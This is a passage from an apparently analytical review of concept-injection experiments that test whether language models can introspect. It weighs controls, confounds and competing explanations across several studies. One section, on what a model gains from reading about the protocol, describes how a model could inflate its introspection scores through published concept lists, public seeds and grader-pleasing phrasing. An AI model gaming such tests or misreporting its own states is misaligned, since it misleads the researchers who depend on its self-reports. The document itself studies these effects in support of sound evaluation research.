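Kulveit found instead that injection shifted the answers to unrelated questions less than the answer to the detection question. The post's author responds that scoring controls by probability can make a large change in the logits look tiny. A member of Kulveit's team objects that the two experiments aren't comparable, because the post's author kept the vector active throughout the model's reply. Both points seem reasonable. The score of −2.83 came from a Qwen model of the same size as the one Kulveit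 tested, so procedural details may decide whether a model appears to detect anything.

### Saying yes to make room for the concept

The comment that changed Morris and Plunkett's minds describes a playwright who is bet $1,000 that they can't work the word "aardvark" naturally into a play. The play is about Wilder Penfield, who stimulated patients' brains with electricity and asked what they experienced. In one scene, Penfield announces that he is about to stimulate a region and asks the patient if he feels anything. The playwright can have the patient say that he sees an aardvark, but the patient has to answer "yes" first.

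The playwright isn't seeing an aardvark and has no interest in what the patient experiences. Shiller suggests that an injected vector may act on a model as the bet acts on the playwright. The vector could then produce a "yes" without any connection to the idea of injection. Morris and Plunkett had thought this direct arrow from intervention to report implausible.

The suggestion relies on models choosing early words to suit later ones, and earlier research by Lindsey found evidence of such planning. It also treats the assistant as a character whose lines the model writes. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* offers some support for this. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text by other people, so the word "I" almost never refers to the model. Shiller asks readers to imagine that a model is continuing a Reddit thread and an injection makes one of the users report a strange thought.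 Most researchers would probably look for a quirk in how the model writes dialogue, and Shiller thinks they should be just as cautious when the speaker is called "assistant".

Lindsey responded to this objection with a follow-up test in which Opus 4.1 could choose any concept if it detected nothing. The success rate was almost as high as before. Shiller accepts this result as decent evidence for Lindsey's interpretation but thinks something subtler could still explain the answers.

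Morris and Plunkett propose a stronger test. The experimenter would tell the model that some trials contain thoughts about one concept, such as apples, then inject a different one, such as dust, and ask whether the model detects an injected thought. Saying "yes" would lead the conversation towards apples, so if the injection only made the model more likely to talk about dust, it should say "no". A "yes" would therefore be strong evidence against the playwright explanation. A "no" would be harder to interpret, because the model might have detected dust but answered "no" because it wasn't the kind of thought the experimenter meant.

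If the open models had said "yes" so that they could go on to mention dust, injecting "dust" should have pushed them further towards "yes" when the question named dust than when it named another concept. It didn't, so the playwright explanation fits those models no better than the claim that they identified the concept. A general disturbance explains their answers more simply. Opus 4.1 could work differently, since it names the right concept far more often than chance without false alarms.

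### Questions about place and strength

A bias towards answering "yes" can't help a model identify which of ten sentences an experimenter has altered. Hahami and colleagues therefore asked where an injection was and how strong it was, instead of asking a yes-or-no question.

In the location test, Llama 3.1 8B read ten numbered sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly." The researchers injected a concept into each sentence in turn and took the sentence number with the highest logit as the model's answer. Chance was 10%. Accuracy reached 88% at layer 2 with strength 5, and 76% one layer later. From layer 11 onwards, it was at or below chance. The 88% is the best result from 77 combinations of layer and strength, but it rests on hundreds of predictions, so luck can't explain it. Accuracy was even higher for some concepts, and at one setting the model located "origami" on every trial.

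In the strength test, the researchers injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths, asked which injection was stronger, and then swapped the strengths. They also subtracted the model's existing preference for answering "1" or "2". At layer 3, the model was right 83% of the time when the strengths were 3 and 7, and 73% when they were 2 and 6. For injections at layers 15 to 30, its average accuracy was 47%, where chance was 50%.

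The answers in both tests show that information about the location and size of a change can reach the model's output, which Hahami and colleagues call partial introspection. Neither test measures detection, because every scored trial contained an injection, and in the location test the researchers prefilled the reply with a claim to have detected one.

The researchers also looked at how the information reaches the final token. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from earlier token positions to later ones. In a simpler version of the test with five sentences, the researchers injected a concept at layer 2 and recorded which sentence gained the most attention from the final token. At layer 3, it was the altered sentence for all 32 heads on every trial. The model needed many more layers to turn this into an answer. When the researchers converted the residual stream at intermediate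 layers directly into token scores, the correct sentence number scored highest 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20.

The injection's effect on the residual stream faded from layer to layer. This would explain why injections at late layers fail, since the model has too few layers left to compute an answer. Hahami and colleagues conclude that the model uses the same mechanisms as for ordinary text and has no special circuit for introspection.

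That conclusion also suggests that a model could pass both tests by naming whichever sentence attracts the most attention. An injection makes a sentence stand out, and a stronger one probably makes it stand out more, so the model would often be right without detecting anything about injected thoughts. Rotating the injection through all ten sentences removes any advantage from a favourite number or an unusual sentence, but the injected sentence still stands out.

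As a control, the experimenter could repeat the injection and ask an unrelated question with the same possible answers, such as having the model guess which sentence a stranger had picked at random. If the model again chose the altered sentence, its success in the original test would show only that the sentence stood out. "Is the Earth flat?" is the equivalent control when the test asks a yes-or-no question.

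Injections in the early layers raise a further doubt because the residual stream at layer 0 contains little beyond the representations of the words themselves, so an injection there is close to a change in the text. Singh and colleagues found that models can't reliably tell such an injection from a change in the text. However, Zou and colleagues' models were poor at locating concept words printed in the prompt, so an ordinary printed word doesn't produce the same response as an injected vector.

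### Answer codes

Experimenters can also keep the yes-or-no question and neutralise the words. On a random half of trials, the prompt could tell the model to answer "K" if it detects an injection and "M" if it doesn't. On the other half, the codes would swap meanings. Suppose an injection makes the model answer "K" on a share p of trials, whatever "K" means. Its hit rate would then be

½ · p + ½ · (1 − p) = ½.

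The result is the same for every p. The model's preference for "K" may be stronger or weaker on control trials, but the same calculation gives a false alarm rate of ½. An injection that only makes one of the words more attractive therefore can't create a gap between the two rates.

Codes can also make naming harder to fake. The prompt could list the possible concepts, each with a randomly assigned letter, and the model would answer with a letter. A vector for "dust" makes the word "dust" more likely, but it doesn't directly make its letter more likely. The vector might still draw the model's attention to "dust" in the list, and the model could then copy the letter next to it.

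The codes also don't prevent a model from settling on an affirmative answer before it looks up the code, as the playwright would. Loss of confidence is an even greater problem. A model might give the code for "no injection" on every control trial, but become so confused by a strong injection that it picks a code at random. Its false alarm rate would be zero and its hit rate 50%, which looks like respectable detection even though the model has detected nothing. To check for this, the experimenter would have to ask factual questions with the same codes, because a confused model would get about half of those wrong too.

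### Shiller's tests of the alternatives

In the December 2026 study of open models, Shiller tested how much of the apparent success could be explained without introspection. The study also covers an error in the opposite direction. Models that describe themselves as AI systems often deny having mental states, so an injected model may answer "no" for that reason rather than because it failed to detect anything. A low hit rate can therefore underestimate what a model detects, just as a push towards "yes" can exaggerate it.

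Shiller thinks definitive conclusions are not yet possible. The study's sceptical reading of the messy results depends partly on the premise that nobody should expect current training to produce introspection by default.

*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* argues for that premise. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what other people wrote, so understanding people is more useful to it than understanding itself. Training on human ratings rewards it for knowing what users like. Introspection might help more in training on mathematics or programming problems with checkable answers, where the model could use it to notice that its approach was failing, although it can usually find that out by rereading its work.

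Lindsey suggests that a mechanism for noticing unexpected activations could be useful, and Shiller agrees that this is plausible, since odd combinations of concepts may deserve closer attention. But Shiller argues that introspection requires more than such a mechanism, because the model would also have to represent the oddity as a fact about itself and be able to reason about it. Even then, the ability might not extend to other states. For example, a model trained to notice when two neighbouring token positions had identical residual streams would probably become good at that task, but there is no clear reason to expect it to become good at reporting anything else.

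Someone who finds introspection more plausible to begin with could read the same mixed results as evidence of a weak ability obscured by these other effects. Better controls would make this starting assumption matter less. For Opus 4.1, measuring the logits on Lindsey's unrelated questions would test more directly for a general push towards "yes", and telling the model to expect the wrong concept would test the playwright explanation more directly, though only Anthropic can run either test.

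## Whether models detect an inner change or only that something is odd

A model could pass a detection test with a general alarm, meaning a mechanism that responds to any unusual processing and makes the model answer "yes". Many injections are large enough to set one off. Rubin and colleagues scaled their injections to the model's own activations. At strength 1 they added a vector as long as the residual stream at a typical token, and at strength 4 they added one four times as long. If the added vector is at right angles to the residual stream, as a random direction very nearly is, the length grows by a factor of

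√(1 + α²),

where α is the strength. That is 1.4 at strength 1 and 4.1 at strength 4. Layers usually rescale the residual stream to a standard length before they read it, which hides the growth, but the original content then shrinks to 71% or 24% of its normal size. An alarm that responded to this shrinkage would catch most strong injections and stay quiet on control trials, whatever the concept was.

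The hidden draw does not exclude such an alarm. It fixes both whether the experimenter injects anything (W) and which concept the experimenter injects (C). If an alarm that responds equally to every concept produces the model's yes-or-no answer Y, then

I(Y; W) > 0, but I(Y; C | W = 1) = 0.

The model's yes-or-no answer carries information about whether there was an injection, so it can't come from text alone. But on trials with an injection, it carries no information about the concept. Singh and colleagues point out that on every injected trial in Lindsey's design, the experimenter has altered the activations and the model's state is unusual, while neither is true on control trials. Even a perfect hit rate therefore couldn't show which of the two the model detected. Naming the concept doesn't settle this, because the injected vector can supply the word after a yes answer.

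### Detection without identification

Lederman and Mahowald's study, first posted in March 2026, is the most detailed evidence that models can detect an injection without identifying the injected concept. They extended Lindsey's 50 concepts to 821 common nouns and injected them into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Detection peaked at 53.9% for Qwen and 31.7% for Llama, while correct identification was far lower. Neither model produced a false alarm, but with only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, the true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%.

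The peak figures probably overstate the models' abilities. Lederman and Mahowald left out garbled replies, and they chose Llama's injection strengths partly because detection reached at least 25% at the best layer. But these choices don't explain the gap between detection and identification. Their grading favoured identification, because they told the grader, a language model, to accept any answer with a related meaning, such as "weather" for "lightning".

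When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. This may be mostly a verbal habit, since without an intervention Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to name a word. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%, but habit can't be the whole explanation there, because Llama gives "apple" a probability of only about 0.01% in reply to the same request.

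Lederman and Mahowald ran three further experiments on how detection relates to content. In the first, they replaced the assistant's scripted "Ok." with the concept word, so the assistant said "Blood." before a trial that injected "blood". They separately measured how this priming affected detection and identification, and they count the results as support for a mechanism that does not depend on content.

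In the second, they stopped the injection before Qwen began to reply. Detection hardly changed, but for injections at layer 50 or later, Qwen mentioned the concept much less often. At layers 20 to 40, stopping early did not significantly change how often it did so. So at the later layers, many of the correct words seem to depend on the vector still being active while Qwen writes.

The third experiment measured when each part of the answer appeared. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply. Correct names came after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20, and after about 43 when it was at layer 35. In many replies, the first token already showed whether Qwen would claim to detect an injection. Lederman and Mahowald infer that the model defaults to "apple" unless the injection is strong enough to push it towards the right word. A name that appears after 43 words is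 also weaker evidence of introspection, because by then the model can use the drift in its own reply as a clue.

Studies of model internals also separate these abilities. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces detection and identification to largely distinct mechanisms. Zou and colleagues asked models to say where an injection was. They found one group of attention heads in the middle layers that influences whether the model reports a change, and another in a later layer that helps select the position.

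In Kulveit's results, the model's answers still carried information about the concept after the injection had stopped, which seems to conflict with the claim that detection does not depend on content. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the effects of an injection can persist without the model recognising them. Both findings can be right, because the concept may influence which word the model picks from a list even if the mechanism that produces a "yes" never uses it.

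### Hands, cows and other models

Lederman and Mahowald repeated Lindsey's check with twenty unrelated questions, running 15,000 injected trials on each model. For each model, only one of the questions it had answered "no" to without an injection showed a marked rise in "yes" answers. Qwen said it had a special interest in fruits on 22.7% of trials, which resembles its tendency to say "apple", and Llama said that snakes have eyelids on 11.2%.

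The injection made "yes" less common on a few questions that the models had wrongly answered "yes" without it. Qwen said without an injection that household fires can destroy diamonds, but it said so on only 51.5% of injected trials, and Llama did on 30.1%. The models answered each question only once without an injection, so these comparisons are rough, but they fit the loss of confidence described in *Introspection or entropy?* better than a general push towards "yes".

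The standard prompt includes a statement that something strange will happen on half of the trials, which might create a more specific bias. Lederman and Mahowald kept that wording but changed the strange event. They told Qwen that on half of the trials they would let it see images, feel that it had hands, touch things or see the user's face. Injection made Qwen somewhat more likely to affirm these claims, but less likely than to affirm an injected thought. They also asked, "Is Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow's mind?" Qwen always said no without an injection, but with one it said yes on up to 12% to 16% of trials at layer 30, compared with detection rates of 30% to 60% for injected thoughts.

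They take the difference as a sign of some real access to internal states. However, a model biased towards "yes" would also agree more readily with a plausible claim, such as that an experimenter has injected a thought, than with an absurd one, such as that it has hands. The comparison shows that plausibility affects the answers, but it doesn't show what the remaining yes answers depend on.

Asking about another model is a better control because an injection into that model is just as plausible as an injection into the model being tested. Lederman and Mahowald showed the injected model a transcript of a researcher questioning a different model, then asked whether that other model had received an injection. The transcript contained no evidence either way. At many layers, the injected model said yes about the other model roughly as often as it did about itself, and sometimes more often. A model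 that could detect that something was odd, but not whose processing was odd, would produce this result.

The model said yes about itself clearly more often than about another model only when the injection was fairly early (at about layers 20 to 35 in Qwen) and had a strength of 5 or 6. An earlier version of the study, *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, treated this gap as evidence of direct access to internal states. Lederman and Mahowald then noticed that the question about another model came in a much longer prompt. When they wrote equally long prompts about the model itself, detection at the early layers fell to about the level for the other model, so prompt length had apparently produced most of the gap.

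A shorter prompt addressed Qwen by name and asked whether it detected a thought injected into a separate participant called "Chat". Qwen answered yes about Chat far more often than it had with the long prompt, though in many cases still significantly less often than it did about itself. Some of the effect therefore survives at the early layers, but Lederman and Mahowald say its sensitivity to wording has made them less confident that it reflects direct access.

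### Adding a manipulation of the text

Singh and colleagues tested the alarm explanation in a study posted in May 2026 and revised in August. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations unchanged but began the prompt with lines such as "You are obsessed with" followed by the concept. In the two-way test, the model could answer only that the researcher had injected a thought or had done nothing. In the three-way test, it could also answer that the researcher had manipulated the prompt.

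The researchers used 32 concepts and injected each concept's vector over the final question, "Trial 1: What do you detect?" For every model except Gemma, they stopped injecting before the reply, because steering the reply as well made it unintelligible. They took the first token of the reply as the model's choice.

| Model | Two-way test | Three-way test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Detects injections with very few false alarms, but also calls text manipulations injections | Near chance, with too many "injection" answers |
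| Qwen3 32B | Same pattern as Llama 3.1 70B | Can't separate the two manipulations and mostly answers "nothing" |
| Gemma 3 27B | Largely repeats Lindsey's pattern | Fails |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Few false alarms and some detection, but a less clear effect than in the 70B model | Guesses at random on both manipulations |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Almost never reports an intervention | Fails |

The researchers remark that if the two-way test measured introspection, Llama 3.1 70B would be much better at it than Claude. The comparison is a little unfair to Claude, because Lindsey also required the model to identify the right concept, while the two-way test scored only its choice between two options.

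Detection rates differed greatly between concepts, so each model's average combines easy and hard cases. When the researchers reworded the three-way test as a conversation, Llama 3.1 70B stopped favouring "injection" and split its answers on injected trials about equally between injection and text manipulation, but it still couldn't tell the two apart. In every version where a model passed the two-way test, it failed the three-way test.

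These failures are good evidence that a model can succeed on the two-way test without recognising an injection as such. They are weaker evidence that the models lack introspection, partly because the injections were made in early layers. Each model in the May version was most accurate with an injection somewhere from layer 2 to layer 8. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, and an injection as early as layer 2 is close to a change in the text. Opus 4.1 did best with injections about two-thirds of the way through its layers, where an injected concept doesn't resemble a printed word.

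Another difficulty is that the model can see the manipulated text. It could recognise a gaslight trial by reading the prompt, without introspection, so failing to do so may reflect confusion about the task. Success would also be ambiguous, because a model that detects only that something is odd could answer "text manipulation" when the prompt contained strange instructions and "injection" when it detected something odd but the prompt contained no such instructions.

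The two versions of the study also differ on what it means if a model can't tell the two manipulations apart. The May version called this ability "a minimal requirement for second-order processing". The revised version drops the requirement and notes that a genuine monitor might represent the content of a state without knowing where it came from. The revision seems right, since people sometimes mistake something they imagined for something they saw and are still aware of what they imagined. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) similarly examines whether models that process images report injected content as injected or as visible. A model that reported it as visible would be wrong about the source but could still be right about the content.

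### First-order and second-order processing

Singh and colleagues accept that even the two-way test meets their privileged-access condition, so their remaining objection is about second-order computation. A second-order process represents something about the model's states, such as "my normal representation was manipulated", while a first-order process only computes with those states.

Every program uses the values in its memory, but a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Similarly, all transformers use their hidden states, yet nobody thinks a sentiment classifier introspects when it labels a review as positive. The same may be true of a model that reports an inner change only because a general signal that something is odd triggers the report.

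The same problem arises with simpler devices, such as a bimetallic strip that bends as it warms. Saying that the strip represents temperature adds little to saying that it bends, unless some larger system uses the bending as a stand-in for temperature. Singh and colleagues argue that an alarm's output similarly counts as knowledge of a state only if the alarm has a role in monitoring. They admit that philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another, and they offer no direct test for representation.

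Their standard also comes from only one family of theories, in which people know their minds through an inner sense or through thoughts about their thoughts. Other philosophers hold that people infer their own states in the same way they infer other people's. Singh and colleagues exclude this weaker notion from their critique and say it is easier to satisfy.

Lederman and Mahowald think the lack of content makes models resemble people. They cite Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 review *Telling More Than We Can Know*, which argued that people explain their own behaviour largely by guessing plausible causes. In one of its studies, shoppers comparing clothes laid out in a row chose the rightmost item four times as often as the leftmost, but they credited the fabric and denied that position had mattered. On Lederman and Mahowald's account, a model similarly gets a signal that something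 has happened and then guesses a likely content, such as "apple". They tentatively conclude that open models can introspect about their internal states.

The comparison works well for the model's wrong guesses. Nisbett and Wilson reported that outside observers made much the same mistakes as the people they were judging, and anyone familiar with Qwen's habits could also guess "apple". The comparison works less well for detection, because the shoppers failed to notice the influence at all, rather than noticing an inner signal and misreading it. Nisbett and Wilson also concluded that explanations like the shoppers' don't come from introspection, so the resemblance can't show that the model's "yes" comes from introspection.

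A closer human parallel would be someone who correctly notices that their heart is racing but blames the wrong cause. Whether the models resemble this person depends on whether their signal is about their own processing. The answers about other models suggest that at many layers the signal isn't, or at least that the models don't use it that way.

The two sides therefore agree on much of the evidence. Lederman and Mahowald separate detection from identification, while Singh and colleagues grant that models can detect injections and ask what the detection consists of. A signal that carries no information about the injected concept could be a crude form of self-monitoring or a first-order reaction to irregularity. We can't tell which it is by testing 821 concepts or by finding no false positives on control trials.

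### Injected states and ordinary ones

Critics also doubt that noticing an injection, or even recognising it as an injection, is evidence that a model can access its ordinary states. An injected vector comes from outside the model's normal processing and can be several times larger than a typical activation. A model might have a mechanism that reacts to such a vector but no way of observing how it usually chooses a word or weighs two options.

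Some evidence suggests that an injected vector's size alone isn't enough to make a model report it. When Zou and colleagues replaced their concept vectors with random directions of the same length, their three models located only 0.84%, 6.71% and 0% of them. These rates are below the 10% expected from guessing among the positions, as would happen if the models mostly answered "none". A detector that responded only to the length of the residual stream should have caught these vectors too.

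A more selective alarm could still explain the result if it responds to a concept that is strongly active for no apparent reason, since a random direction wouldn't trigger it. Random directions may also disturb later layers less than concept vectors of the same length do. Opus 4.1 noticed a few random vectors, but only at high strength, which fits either explanation.

Ferrara tries to remove this second difficulty with impact-matched perturbations, which match the event under test in the disturbance they cause instead of in length. If a model reports the event no more often than it reports an equally disruptive change of another kind, its reports are no evidence that it has access to that event in particular.

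In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a pain state into language models. The state changed the models' behaviour, and researchers could still read it from the activations at the point where the answer forms. After training, a model could name the state without error. Without this training, models reported the state no more often with the pain vector than with matched controls in any of the study's protocols, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. This is consistent with an alarm that responds to the pain vector and its controls alike.

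### Results that would separate an alarm from a monitor

An alarm and a monitor should answer differently only when processing is unusual without an intervention, or when an intervention doesn't make processing unusual. The table shows how each should answer the question "Did someone alter your activations?"

| Trial | General alarm | Monitor of interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Injection that makes the activations unusual | Yes | Yes |
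| Strange text that makes them equally unusual | Yes | No |
| Injection that keeps them within their usual range | No | Yes |
| Ordinary text with no injection | No | No |

Lindsey's test compares the first and last rows, where the predictions agree. Singh and colleagues added a condition close to the second row but didn't measure whether their instructions disturbed the activations as much as the injections did.

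If a text were matched to an injection so exactly that both produced identical activations from some layer onwards, at every token position, no later computation could tell them apart. The May version of the study acknowledges that some prompts probably come close to this, so failing to distinguish such a pair would not count against a monitor. The best pairs would be equally unusual overall but differ in how the activations arose. When text makes a model's activations strongly represent dust, the cause is in the prompt. An injection leaves no such cause at earlier positions or in earlier layers, and a monitor could in principle use this mismatch.

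For the third row, an experimenter could copy activations from the same model's run on another, randomly chosen text. The model would have produced each copied vector itself, although the vector might still be out of place in its new context. Anthropic's swap of "rugby" for "soccer" was similar, but it only tested which sport the model would name. If a model detected such copies but reported no change after equally disruptive text, a general alarm would be an unlikely explanation. The result would also show sensitivity to states much closer to the model's ordinary ones.

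Even then, Singh and colleagues would want more evidence, because a detector tuned to some mark of injection could give all the right answers. They suggest checking how the rest of the model uses the signal. If the signal represents "my processing is abnormal", it should respond to several kinds of abnormality, and the model should use it for more than answering the experimenter's question. For example, a model solving an arithmetic problem during an injection might hedge without being asked. Researchers could then disable the suspected monitor and check whether the hedging and the reports disappear while the arithmetic stays the same. That result would be evidence of a separate process that monitors the one doing the arithmetic.

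Lederman and Mahowald have already begun a simpler test of their reading. Their content-free signal should make a model say yes about itself and no about "Chat" when the two prompts match in length and form. If the gap at the early layers held up across many wordings, the signal would be at least partly about the model's own processing. If the gap vanished, the model would be saying yes because it detected something odd and attributed it to whichever system the question mentions.

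## What a model gains from reading about the protocol

When a model detects an injection, something has to lead it to describe the signal it detected as an injected thought. Since October 2025, a model could have learned that description from the internet, where *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* is available along with many of the follow-up studies, some of their code and forum discussions about them. Developers gather training text from the internet, so newer models may know the whole protocol before anyone tests them.

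Reading about the protocol is a concern for models trained after Lindsey's paper came out. It can't explain the paper's own results, because Opus 4.1 was released almost three months earlier. The Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models are older still.

### What the papers reveal

Lindsey's appendix gives the exact wording of the prompt, including the statement that half of the trials contain an injection. It also lists all 50 concepts, including "dust" and "silver", and gives the grader's instructions, with sample replies that pass and fail. For example, a reply passes if it says "I think I detect an injected thought about" and then names the right word.

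The paper also reproduces whole replies. After an injection of "constellations", Opus 4.1 mentioned Orion and the Big Dipper, and added that nothing in the conversation gave it a reason to think about stars. A model could learn from such examples how a successful subject talks, as well as the typical failures, such as describing a speck of dust as if it were visible.

The twenty unrelated questions are also public, and other researchers have reused many of them. This weakens a control rather than the test itself. A model that has read that the answer to all twenty is "no" may give that answer more firmly. An injection that pushes it towards "yes" would then be less likely to change its answers, so the control would appear to show no bias even if the push was as strong as before.

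### What the details are worth to a guesser

Several models' most common wrong guess is "apple", which isn't one of Lindsey's 50 concepts, so a model that always says it will almost never be right. A model that has read the list could say "dirigibles" every time and be right on 1 trial in 50.

Suppose that without the list, a model would have to guess among 10,000 equally likely nouns. Identifying the right one would take log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits of information, while identifying it among the 50 on the list takes log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits. Reading the list therefore provides about 7.6 bits. The remaining 5.6 bits depend on the trial's random draw, which no published text contains. As long as the draws are uniform, further reading can't raise the score above 2%.

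Knowing that half of the trials contain an injection helps even less, because a model that is guessing still can't tell which ones. A model with a faint internal signal could use the figure to decide how strong the signal must be before it answers "yes", but this raises or lowers its hit rate and false alarm rate together. With a d′ of 1, for example, a neutral model has a hit rate of 69% and a false alarm rate of 31%, while a cautious one might have rates of 16% and 2%.

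*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* varied the prompt given to Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B. One version falsely stated that 20% of trials had injections and told the model to be conservative. Both models still detected injections at moderate rates without false alarms, as they did with the original prompt. Another version hinted at what an injected thought is like, such as a word "on the tip of your tongue". With these hints, both models had more false alarms and fewer hits than with the original prompt. Describing the experience may simply give a model something to imagine.

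### Where publication does raise scores

Reading about the protocol helps a model when testers inject some concepts more often than others, because the model can learn which ones they favour. If a tester who wanted to reproduce a famous example injected "dust" on 10 of 50 trials, a model that always reported dust would be right on 20% of trials, matching Opus 4.1's best rate. Control trials would expose this strategy, because the model would report dust even when nothing had been injected.

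Public code can create a similar leak. Programmers often start a program's random choices from a fixed number, called a seed, so that others can reproduce the results. Anyone with the code and the seed can work out the order of the concepts. A model could use that order only if the prompt revealed the trial number. Lindsey's prompt doesn't reveal it, because it uses "Trial 1" every time.

Free-form answers are more vulnerable, because a model can learn the style that graders reward. Suppose a model passes on 20 of 100 injection trials, and on another 30 it says the right word before reporting an injected thought. Under Lindsey's rules, those 30 are failures. If the model has learned to report an injected thought before naming it, all 50 could pass, even though the injection affects the model exactly as before. The false alarm rate could stay at zero, because control trials have no injected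 word to prompt the report. The higher score would still depend on the hidden draw, but the improvement would come from phrasing rather than better access to the model's internal states.

Contamination is a worse problem if nobody compares the model's answer with a known intervention. Ferrara points out that a true report and one that merely sounds true then get the same score. Scoring a model's description by its similarity to the correct one has a milder version of this problem, since the description gets some credit for being on the right topic.

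Single transcripts are the weakest evidence. Imagine a model that always says "yes" and names a random word from the published list. Over 50 injection trials, the chance of at least one correct answer is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

Someone who posted only that transcript would appear to have a striking result. Lindsey calls the paper's opening examples "intentionally cherry-picked", meaning that the injection strengths and the prompts used to produce the vectors weren't chosen at random, but also reports success rates and control trials. Readers who find the transcripts elsewhere may not see those rates or controls.

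### Putting the research in the prompt

Nobody has yet trained two otherwise identical models, one with and one without text about concept injection, and compared them on the test. The nearest experiment is *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel et al., February 2026, revised November 2026), which put a document about introspection in the prompt and measured how it changed the model's answers.

The researchers mainly tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers. As a model reads, it stores numbers called keys and values for each token position, and attention heads at later positions use them. The researchers applied a steering vector to layers 21 to 42 while the model processed the explanation of the experiment and a scripted reply containing only a pair of brackets. They then removed the vector and asked whether the model had detected an injected thought. The visible text was the same with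 and without the injection, so the model could detect it only through the stored keys and values.

The researchers prefilled the answer with "The answer is" and recorded the probability of "yes" as the next token. They averaged the results over nine concepts and ten versions of each vector. Without a document, the injection raised this probability from 0.2% to 0.3%, so the model's replies would all have been denials.

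The document first tells the model that it can introspect, despite anything it may have heard to the contrary. It then explains how information from earlier positions reaches later ones and quotes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this text in the prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%. Adding the document increased the hit rate by almost 40 percentage points and the false alarm rate by only 0.6.

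A general willingness to say "yes" can't account for this. In terms of L, the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", the averages are roughly as follows:

| Prompt | L without injection | L with injection | Effect of injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | −6.2 | −5.8 | 0.4 |
| Document about AI introspection | −4.8 | −0.4 | 4.4 |

The document made the answer about ten times more sensitive to the injection. If it had only made the model more likely to say "yes" with or without an injection, the injection would still have added about 0.4 to L, raising it from −4.8 to −4.4, for a hit rate of about 1.2%.

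The researchers also had the model pick the injected concept from a shuffled, numbered list of all nine. On this task, the document raised the information from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, as mentioned earlier. These figures come from layer 62, because the signal drops sharply in the last two layers, so they describe what the model had computed by that layer, not what it would have written.

An average also hides large differences between concepts. With the document, the model was right about 30% of the time across the nine concepts, where chance was 11%. It picked "programming" on 99.7% of the trials where that was the correct answer and "truth" on 95.6%, but "bread" on 0.2%. It also often picked "programming" and "truth" when they were wrong, and together they made up three-quarters of its answers. vgel, Vaněk and colleagues explain in their LessWrong summary that they chose the nine partly because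 the model detected them well, and that the model couldn't name the concepts without a list.

### Control questions

The researchers asked other questions after the same injections. The probability of "yes" moved by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with an obvious answer, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. It moved by up to 8 points on matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and by up to 25.8 points on four questions that often confuse the model, including whether snakes have eyelids.

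The largest shift on the detection question was 39.1 points, so the document's effect exceeds all of these. But with several of the other documents, answers to the confusing questions shifted more than answers to the detection question. An injection seems to affect answers the model is unsure about, and part of the document's effect could come from making the model unsure whether it can introspect.

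Random noise of the same size as the concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" by an average of only 0.24 points over 16 combinations of prompt and document, compared with 21.1 for the concept vectors. The model's answers therefore depended on more than the size of the disturbance.

### The opposite result in Llama

The team repeated the experiment on two larger models, with three versions of each vector. The table gives accuracy as the average of the hit rate and the share of control runs in which the model answered "no", so guessing scores 50%.

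| Model | No document | Document about AI introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

Llama did well until it read the document. Its false alarm rate then rose to 97%, and its accuracy of 37.9% implies a hit rate of about 73%, so it reported an injection more often when there was none than when there was one. A tester who ran only injection trials would have seen only the hit rate and might have concluded that the document had taught Llama to introspect.

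### An existing ability or a way of talking

The researchers favour the view that the document brings out an ability the model already has. *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, vgel's first version of this work, compares a model to an ecosystem of circuits. Some always push towards denying introspection, others always push towards claiming it, and a few push towards "yes" only after an injection. On this view, the document weakens the push towards denial enough for the few accurate circuits to influence the answer.

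Alternatively, the document may supply a way of talking. It describes an AI system that notices injected thoughts, and the model continues the conversation as such a system would. The injection disturbs the stored numbers, and the document leads the model to express that disturbance as "yes". The injection still makes the report correct, but the model had no process for monitoring its own states before it read the document.

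The evidence from Qwen 32B partly supports the first view. Without the document, there were already 0.61 bits of information about the concept. When the researchers converted the intermediate layers into token probabilities, they also found signs of detection from about layer 48 onwards, which faded just before the output. The document therefore can't have created the signal. But a lasting trace of an injection doesn't show that the model can recognise one, and the Kulveit team accepts that its results don't establish this kind of monitoring.

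Accuracy also depended on the document's content. The experiment tested every combination of six document conditions and four descriptions of the intervention. With the true description, accuracy was 70% for the document about AI introspection and no more than 57% for any of the others, which included one on the history of human introspection and an upbeat one about balcony gardening. So neither a positive tone nor the general topic of introspection was enough to produce the higher accuracy.

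But the model didn't need accurate content. With the same document, it reached 84% when the researchers falsely told it that they had fine-tuned its weights. When they asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", it reached 68% with no document and 84% with meaningless Latin filler. A longer text may help simply because the injection covers all of it, so the vector affects more token positions. The salience question is also easier to answer without self-monitoring, since an injected concept is salient by design.

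The wrong text could create false reports. Given a poetic document about attention and salience, Qwen 32B gave "yes" a probability of 47% before any injection, and injecting a concept lowered that probability. Like Llama's false alarms, this shows that a text can change how a model talks about itself without improving its access to its internal states.

vgel found a further hint of this when the prompt asked the model to complete the phrase "the injected thought seems to be". Injecting "cat" raised the probability of "cat" to only about 0.5%. The words that gained most were ones like "inject", "concept" and "thought", and with the document in the prompt, the beginning of "Anthropic". The injection had apparently made the model more likely to talk about the text it was reading.

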